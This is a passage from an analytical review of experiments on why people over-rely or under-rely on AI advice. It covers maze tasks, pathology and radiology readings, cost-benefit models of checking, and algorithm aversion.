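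Chen and colleagues' timings support the same interpretation. Written explanations raised over-reliance from 66% to 75% among tutors and from 76% to 80% among the other participants, and they reduced under-reliance. But people took 10 to 12 seconds per item with a written explanation, compared with 6 or 7 with the verdict alone. Highlighting also slowed them down but had no reliable effect on over-reliance, which is hard to explain if people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. People probably do read explanations but often fail to test them, for lack of either effort or knowledge.

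### Justified trust

Someone who accepts nearly everything a usually accurate AI says will also accept its occasional errors, but isn't necessarily being lazy. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, while a person working as hard as possible is right in 75% and can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The person's best policy is to accept every answer. Their over-reliance rate is then 100%, because they accept all of the AI's wrong answers, yet their combined accuracy is as high as they can get it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system may be optimal.

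This account shares premise 3 with the miser account: people follow a general rule about the AI. If the rule reflects justified trust, people should accept more or less advice depending on the AI's record, and making the advice easier to check should matter only if it lets them catch errors they would otherwise miss. If people are saving effort, they should accept less advice as checking gets easier, even when they could have caught the same errors before. The maze experiments vary how hard the advice is to check in order to distinguish the two accounts.

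Experimenters often give participants good reason to trust the AI. Chen and colleagues made the AI's first five suggestions correct in every condition, and Dratsch and colleagues did the same for the first ten mammograms. Participants who then accepted a wrong suggestion were relying partly on the AI's earlier accuracy, which the experimenters had arranged.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers some evidence that justified trust isn't the whole explanation. If feedback had merely taught people that the chatbot was unreliable, they should have rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. Instead, they rejected more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. They must have been examining individual puzzles more carefully, which implies that people without pay or feedback had been putting in less effort than they could.

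Trust in an AI could become a habit even if it was justified at first. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students who repeatedly hand problems to a chatbot come to do so automatically, as a new System 1 response. If so, we would expect them to keep accepting a good AI's advice for a while after it gets worse, even when its errors are easy to see. An experiment with a single short session can't test this prediction.

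### Anchoring on the AI's number

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. A pathologist who sees an AI's estimate of the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample could make a real effort to estimate it themselves and still end up too close to the AI's figure.

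Researchers measure the pull by comparing a person's initial estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A cognitive miser who copied the AI would have a weight of 1. Anchoring predicts a partial shift. Unlike the miser account, it also predicts some pull from a number that people know is meaningless.

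In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology staff, most of them experienced pathologists, estimate tumor cell percentages in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants saw the same images again with estimates from a working AI. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The AI reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 readings, or about 7%, a participant followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one. In 29 readings, the AI's advice corrected a mistake.

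Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the average error in them was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). Participants in this experiment already had the AI's estimate on the screen, whereas Shaw and Nave's had to spend time asking for advice. That may be why time pressure increased reliance in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment but not in Shaw and Nave's.

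Most participants evidently didn't just copy the AI, but the results don't establish anchoring either. Moving about halfway toward independent advice is roughly what a sensible person would do, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also ignores the direction of a change, so a pathologist who disregarded the AI and happened to give a different estimate two weeks later would score above zero. Hurried estimates are less consistent, which could raise the score without any extra reliance. Both accounts predict more reliance under time pressure, so finding it doesn't help to choose between them. A better test would show some pathologists an arbitrary number and have others repeat the task with no number.

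Anchoring also does little to explain choices between separate answers, such as two diagnoses, because a person can't settle on something in between, as they could with estimates of 20% and 40%.

### Inability to spot the error

People may also accept wrong advice because they can't tell it is wrong, however hard they try. In that case, knowledge should help them reject it, while pay, extra time and prompts to think should make little difference. Their errors should also cluster on cases they would find difficult alone.

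There is evidence for each prediction about knowledge and difficulty. When the suggestion was wrong in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers were right 24.8% of the time, close to the rate for inexperienced readers. But experience may also make checking less tiring, so a cognitive miser could show the same pattern. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people working without the AI got about 30% of all items wrong, but more than half of the items that the AI got wrong. Many of the errors that looked like over-reliance came from items that were hard for everyone.

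A randomized trial of physicians shows how hard it is to tell whether people accept wrong advice because they can't spot the error or because they are saving effort. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

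Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* attributes this to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. On three cases, doctors given the flawed set received bad advice and also missed out on correct advice, and either could have lowered their scores. Doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste is unlikely to explain the result. Some may have checked the advice and missed the errors, and others may not have checked it.

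Inability can't fully explain why people accept wrong advice, though. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback raised the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 42.4% to 64.2%, so many people who would otherwise have missed puzzles were capable of solving them. When a chatbot gave wrong advice, the same group that received pay and feedback solved only 45.5%, so the advice led some of them to miss puzzles they could have solved.

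Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, found something similar with 342 Chinese students. All of them answered questions, and two of the three groups answered again after consulting ChatGPT. Students accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, but those who had to reflect briefly before giving their final answer accepted 39.7%. Ren reports that they did not reject AI advice indiscriminately. Because the reflection step did not supply the correct answers, many of these students must already have been able to reject wrong advice that they would otherwise have accepted. Much of the wrong advice that they still accepted after reflecting may have been advice they could not recognize as wrong.

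## Over-reliance as a weighing of costs and benefits

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not a fixed feature of the mind. They point out that people don't skip every check. For example, people rarely send an email program's suggested reply when they write to their boss about something important, and they correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood them. On this view, a person with AI advice compares doing the task alone, checking the advice, and simply accepting it. Each option has costs, such as effort and time, and benefits, such as pay. People choose whichever seems to offer the best value, although Vasconcelos and colleagues think this weighing is unconscious.

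This view could explain why explanations did so little to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments, including those of Bansal and colleagues. When the task is to answer a question about a short text, reading the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the text itself. The explanation doesn't make checking easier, so people have no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

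### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues put their view in words, but a simple inequality can illustrate it. A person should check AI advice when

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking finds and corrects the error, *V* is the value of a right answer and *c* is the cost of checking. This is the resource-rational rule applied to advice, since *p* × *d* is how much checking raises the chance of being right.

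Suppose an AI suggests which exit leads out of a maze and is right 80% of the time, so *p* is 0.2. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | *d* | *V* | *p* × *d* × *V* | *c* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 1.0 | 50 cents | 10 cents | 2 cents | Check |
| Large maze, no explanation | 0.8 | 50 cents | 8 cents | 15 cents | Accept |
| Large maze, AI's route drawn on it | 0.9 | 50 cents | 9 cents | 3 cents | Check |
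| Large maze, no explanation, higher reward | 0.8 | $1.00 | 16 cents | 15 cents | Check |

Checking takes so little effort in the small maze that an explanation wouldn't change whether people do it. Finding the way through the large maze by hand takes more effort than it is worth, but a clear explanation or a higher reward makes checking worthwhile.

Checking can stop being worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking its drawn route in the large maze would be worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 50 = 2.25 cents, less than the 3 cents it costs. The person should then accept every answer. Their over-reliance rate would be 100%, and they would get more answers wrong than before (5% instead of 2%), but they would be better off because of the effort they saved.

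The inequality leaves out the risk that a person who checks will reject correct advice. If that happened with 5% of correct suggestions, it would cost 0.8 × 0.05 × $1.00 = 4 cents in the last row of the table. Checking would then be worth 12 cents instead of 16, and accepting without checking would again be the better choice.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their view in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. (The participant counts of the separate experiments add up to more than that, because the second and third reused earlier participants as comparison groups. The new recruits numbered 340, 170, 31, 114 and 76.)

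Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the AI's route on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. Everyone first practiced with feedback on their answers and then worked without it.

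In the first experiment, half the participants did small and medium mazes and the other half did large mazes. Without explanations, people accepted wrong suggestions far more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the large mazes, where it also made people more accurate overall.

The second experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which participants had to match to the maze step by step. In the fourth, everyone did large mazes and earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

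| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in over-reliance (95% interval) | Odds of accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route against none, first experiment | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 times lower |
| | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 times lower |
| | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times lower |
| Highlighted route against written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 times lower |
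| | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 times lower |
| 50 cents against 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 times lower |
| Highlighted route against none, fourth experiment | Large | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 times lower |

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state the scale of their estimates, but the estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, and the last column converts them on that assumption. For example, someone who accepts wrong advice half the time would accept it about 15% of the time if the odds of accepting it were 5.7 times lower, and about 28% if they were 2.5 times lower.

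The third experiment tried to make the AI's errors in large mazes obvious. When the AI's suggested route crossed a wall, 16 people saw the highlighting stop at the wall, and 15 others saw it turn blue beyond the wall. Those who saw the blue line never accepted a wrong suggestion. But each of them received only about three wrong suggestions, so the group had roughly 45 chances to over-rely, and a true over-reliance rate of a few percent could easily have produced the same result.

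The fifth experiment measured how much participants valued explanations, using the method that Westbrook and colleagues had used for the N-back. Participants chose between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but included an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. Still, someone who meant to accept every suggestion would have no reason to pay for an explanation.

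### How well the mazes support the view

Comparing highlighted and written routes helps to distinguish relying on the AI to save effort from relying on it out of justified trust. Both kinds of explanation came from an equally accurate AI and described the same sort of route, so a patient reader could in principle catch an error with either. People still accepted more wrong advice when checking was laborious. Written directions didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, which counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. But readers can lose their place in a long list of directions, so written directions probably lower *d* as well as raise *c*, and some participants may have tried to check and failed.

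The bonus is a cleaner test because it changes only *V*. People over-relied less when more money was at stake, as the view predicts, but making the reward 50 times larger had a much smaller effect than highlighting a route. Perhaps participants already wanted to be right, so the money added little. They may also have responded to costs and benefits but given effort far more weight than it deserved, as a cognitive miser would.

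The evidence that explanations help only with hard tasks is weaker. In the small mazes, the interval runs from odds about five times higher with an explanation to odds about nine times lower, which is too wide to show that explanations make no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report no direct test of whether explanations helped more in large mazes than in small ones. They expected the benefit of explanations in large mazes to depend on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, but found no reliable sign that it did. An exploratory analysis suggested that in medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people who enjoy thinking.

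Before the maze experiments, the same researchers had preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the AI's explanation highlighted its answer in the text. No large effect appeared, so they stopped both studies early. They concluded that five paragraphs weren't hard enough, because many participants reported skimming for key words. That is a reasonable guess, but if researchers can always blame a failed prediction on a task that was too easy, no result can disprove the view. Researchers therefore need to measure how much effort a task and its explanation take before they look at over-reliance, for example by using prices like those in the fifth experiment.

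### Explanations that can't be checked

A maze is an unusual task because finding the way through is slow, but anyone can see whether a highlighted route crosses a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer, and that most don't. They classified 29 comparisons from published experiments. In five, including the mazes, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. The pattern is somewhat less impressive because Fok and Weld classified the experiments after their results had been published.

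The format of an explanation matters less than whether it helps a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may miss that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Even in a maze task, an explanation may not make the answer easy to verify. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of three exits is closest to the start. Highlighting the route to one exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. And when an AI predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, nothing it highlights can confirm the prediction.

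In the inequality, an explanation like the one for the film review barely lowers *c*, and it may lower *d* by making a wrong answer look reasonable. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanations were also ideal in that a route through a wall always meant the suggested exit was wrong. Real AIs sometimes reach a right answer for a bad reason, so a person who rejects every answer with a flawed explanation will reject some correct ones.

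Some chatbot answers may be more like the mazes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when the answers cited sources. That fits the cost-benefit view, since readers can use a citation to check the answer.

### Misjudged costs

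People can only weigh the costs and benefits they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using easier and harder versions of short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. In one study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with help. Some were asked about help from a chatbot, and the others about help from another participant. A second sample of 1,001 people did the tasks either alone or with the chatbot.

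| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with the chatbot | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions, using the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower, largely because they had to type or paste in the question. People judged their own speed fairly well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They correctly expected the chatbot to take little effort but overestimated the effort of working alone.

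Experience didn't correct these beliefs. In another study, people who had to use the chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, versus 27.7% for those who did the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, but they measured later choices within a single session, where inertia could produce the same result.

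These studies recorded whether people used a chatbot, not whether they checked its answers, so applying them to over-reliance requires an extra inference. Often the only way to check an answer is to redo the task, which is the kind of effort people overestimated. Suppose checking a suggestion is worth 9 cents and costs 3 cents, but a person expects it to cost 10. They will accept the suggestion without checking it and lose 6 cents on average. People may also misjudge *p*, as Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done when a chatbot that was wrong about half the time made them more confident.

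Such a person is weighing costs and benefits but stops thinking too early by the standard of their own goals, which is why "cognitive miser" is a criticism. Telling them how long checking really takes might help more than urging them to think harder. The error about time probably matters less in settings like radiology, where the advice appears beside the image and nobody has to type a question.

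### Can over-reliance be rational?

Even someone who judges every cost correctly will sometimes accept wrong advice. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish two standards for appropriate reliance. The outcome-graded standard, which most experimenters use, depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Under the strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the AI is more likely than they are to be right. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details, where an AI predicts that both applicants will repay but only one does. By the outcome-graded standard, a loan officer who accepted both predictions over-relied in one case, although no one could have distinguished the two applications.

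Biswas (2026) makes a similar point in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, using a mathematical model in which simulated people work alone, accept an AI's answer or check it at a cost. Even when accepting is the best policy, it can be measured as over-reliance. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and a partly right answer counts as half an error, the measured over-reliance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 per case. Biswas prefers to measure regret, which is how much worse people do than they would under the best policy. In the simulations, over-reliance on hard tasks was higher with a poor AI than with a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but regret was lower (0.167 against 0.441), partly because people would also have done badly on those tasks alone.

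Neither of Fok and Weld's standards counts effort. Once effort counts, a person can reasonably accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition for someone who must either accept the advice or do the task alone. The person does best to accept if

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − (effort ÷ stakes)

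where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Take a person who is right 85% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the effort of doing the task is as bad as losing 5 cents and the stakes are 50 cents, the right-hand side is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so the person should accept. With stakes of $2.00 it is 0.825, and the person should do the task.

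If accepting is the best policy given the costs, calling it a bias needs a further argument, such as that the person has misjudged the costs or that somebody else is harmed by the mistakes. A radiologist who accepts an AI's reading saves their own effort, but the patient suffers if the reading is wrong. In the example of the large maze without an explanation, checking was worth 8 cents to the person and cost 15. If a wrong answer also cost a bystander 50 cents, checking would be worth 16 cents to the two of them together. That is more than it cost, so not checking would be the wrong choice overall, even though it was sensible for the person. In an experiment with real payoffs, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that over-reliance often hurt third parties as well as the people who took the advice. In such cases the problem is the incentives, and the person's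 reasoning may be sound.

Changing the incentives isn't easy either. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to label distorted photographs with help from an AI. The first group earned 6 pence for each correct label. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to label the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had labeled it themselves when the AI was unsure. The first group accepted the AI's label outright for 50.5% of photographs, the second for 13.0% and the third for 19.9%.

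Accuracy was similar across the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise scores, but with 60 people per group, differences this small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Some of the increase in independence was also only apparent, because participants in the second group often chose to label a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. They gave the AI's label in this way 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group with no bonus to collect. Both bonuses also made people less willing to accept the AI's label for photographs that the AI usually labelled better than they did.

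## Why people reject correct AI advice

When an AI is usually right, people can make more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, where the AI was right in 75% of trials, Mishra and colleagues found that participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7%. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance, even though participants accepted most of the wrong advice.

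People may under-rely on AI advice to save effort. Rejecting advice can be just as easy as accepting it for someone who already has an answer or has stopped paying attention to the AI.

### How rejecting advice could save effort

People who have already chosen an answer can keep it without further work, but taking contrary advice seriously means reconsidering the case. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) counts this work as a downside of AI advice. Psychologists call a preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. According to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), Samuelson and Zeckhauser demonstrated it in a questionnaire study of 486 students. Saving effort is only one possible cause of this bias.

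Advice can also be hard to interpret. A radiologist who learns that an AI puts the chance of disease at 35% still has to work out how that should change their own opinion. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests that people find this laborious and so ignore the number or use a crude rule.

Finally, a person may decide that a system is unreliable and reject its correct advice without judging each case, just as someone who assumes the system is usually right may accept its wrong advice.

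| How rejecting saves effort | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Keeping the first answer | People reject more advice if they answer before seeing it, and they defend wrong first answers about as readily as right ones |
| Ignoring advice that is hard to interpret | People accept more of the same advice when it comes in a simpler form |
| Following a general rule | People reject right and wrong advice at similar rates, whatever the details of the case |

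People mostly keep their first answers when an AI disagrees with them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Out of every 100 cases, they got about 14 wrong because they rejected correct advice and about 3 wrong because they accepted incorrect advice.

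Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. When the AI was right, this person would side with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to change their own answers to agree with it. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having already given an answer, because everyone who had to change theirs had just got the case wrong, while the second person was drawn from the whole group. It also doesn't show whether people kept their answers to avoid work or because they were sure of them.

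Results on conflicting advice are similarly ambiguous. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. They switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams may have switched less often because choosing between the AIs took effort, or because disagreement gave them weaker evidence than agreement.

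### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this reluctance. In their first study, 361 people used application details to predict how MBA students had ranked among their classmates. One group first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model next to the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

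The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had watched it outperform them. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), likewise concludes that people hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones.

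Saving effort is a poor explanation for why people reject correct AI advice. In the last of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people chose between a model's forecasts and another participant's, so neither choice took more work than the other. People who had seen the model's forecasts still chose the model less often than people who hadn't.

But participants made a single choice that covered all later forecasts, and never had to judge advice about a particular student. The experiment shows how people come to believe that a system is unreliable, but not why they would keep rejecting its advice when they could see it was right. Saving effort might be part of the reason, so algorithm aversion and the miser account could both be true of the same person.

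### Own reasons, overconfidence and responsibility

People discount advice from other people too. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes one explanation, which is that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's. If so, they should reject less advice when the AI gives its reasons, and resist advice more when it is far from their first opinion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often do resist such advice more, although clinicians in one experiment moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first. A cognitive miser might also resist such advice, since a large disagreement takes more work to resolve.

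Overconfidence is a simpler explanation. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, another experiment found that people who overestimated their own performance under-relied on an accurate AI. Dietvorst and colleagues' second study also supports this explanation. When they paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within 5, people were more confident in their own forecasts and fewer chose the model, although confidence in the model hadn't changed. Overconfident people may be working hard, and rejecting the advice would often be the right policy if they were as good as they think.

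The person who makes the final decision usually has to answer for it, and a doctor may find it easier to defend their own mistake than to explain why they followed a machine. If so, under-reliance should increase when people expect to be held accountable, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people paid for accuracy relied on an AI less and overrode it more, but they were right to do so because its advice was usually wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where the chatbot was right about half the time, pay and feedback slightly increased acceptance of its correct answers.

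### Trust and both kinds of error

If people follow a general rule about an AI, that rule should affect both how often they reject its correct advice and how often they accept its wrong advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, examined this with 60 people who answered science questions and 20 doctors who diagnosed written cases. For each of 30 decisions, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct answer. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each decision.

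Srinivasan and Thomason counted only the decisions in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Among those where the AI was right, under-reliance was the share in which the person did not switch to its answer (1 minus relative AI reliance). Among those where the AI was wrong, over-reliance was the share in which the person did switch.

Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions of everyone who did the same task with the same kind of AI, grouped them by how much trust the person had reported just before, and calculated the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance at each level of trust. Across the three sets of participants, under-reliance fell as trust rose (correlations of −0.74 to −0.90), while over-reliance increased (0.50 to 0.78). Doctors rejected correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

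These correlations are high partly because each one is calculated from at most 11 averages. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time when their trust is 0, and 3 percentage points more often for each step up the scale, reaching 60% at a trust of 10. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if all levels of trust are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.19, so trust would account for less than 4% of the variation in whether people switch.

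Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that someone who rarely trusts the AI contributes many of the low-trust decisions. The correlations could therefore arise because skeptical people reject more advice, even if nobody's behavior changes as their own trust rises or falls. The two correlations are also not independent findings. If trust makes people more willing to switch in general, they will accept more right advice and more wrong advice. We would expect this if people follow a general rule, but they might do so either to save effort or because they can't tell which advice is right.

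Srinivasan and Thomason tried to reduce under-reliance by showing users an explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust fell below 5. In a test with a real language model, low-trust users who saw these explanations rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a group without explanations. In a separate experiment, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before its answer, did not help. Explanations should reduce rejection if people reject advice because they know only their own reasons, but also if they reject it to save effort and the explanation makes the advice easier to assess.

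### An AI that sometimes withheld advice

A better test of the miser account would change how much work the advice creates without changing its quality. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that came close to this. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, each with two good answers and two or three bad ones. They chose an answer, read the AI's advice, and then saw the question again with their first choice already filled in.

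One group received AI advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the person's first choice, in both groups. The table shows how often people switched to that option. "Self-rated experts" are the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

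| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts also found the advice less burdensome when the AI sometimes withheld it (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Everyone else rated the burden the same in both groups.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that self-rated experts rejected so much advice because they tired of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was bad, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, although this drop could be due to chance. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Algorithm aversion after a visible error can't explain the rejections, because the advice was never wrong and nobody received feedback.

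This is the most direct evidence that saving effort contributes to under-reliance, but the effect mediated by burden is small. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that the lighter burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. They found almost no remaining effect of withholding advice, but they modeled this effect as the same for experts and everyone else. Since acceptance rose in one group and fell in the other, an average near zero doesn't mean that burden explains the experts' behavior. Participants also rated the burden at the end, so those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered it as more tiresome.

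Many of the rejections were also harmless, because someone whose first answer was good gained nothing by switching to the other good answer. Among experts whose first answer was bad, withholding advice multiplied the odds of accepting it by about 2.6, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Overconfidence may be at least as important as effort in explaining why people reject correct AI advice. How people responded when the AI gave no advice depended on how skilled they thought they were, not on how often their first answers were good.

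### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Professionals can consider an AI's advice and still rely on it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy.

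The radiologists did take notice of the AI. Its estimates reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, and they spent about 4% longer on each case. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the two sources of information correctly. They described each radiologist's final opinion as

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

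where odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if not. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. In the model that fit best, the radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion.

For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 0.25), and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 9. The correct final odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at only 34%.

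The AI's estimates made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Underweighting the AI doesn't explain this, because it would only limit the benefit of the advice. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence. Because the estimate and their own judgment came largely from the same X-ray, they partly counted the same evidence twice.

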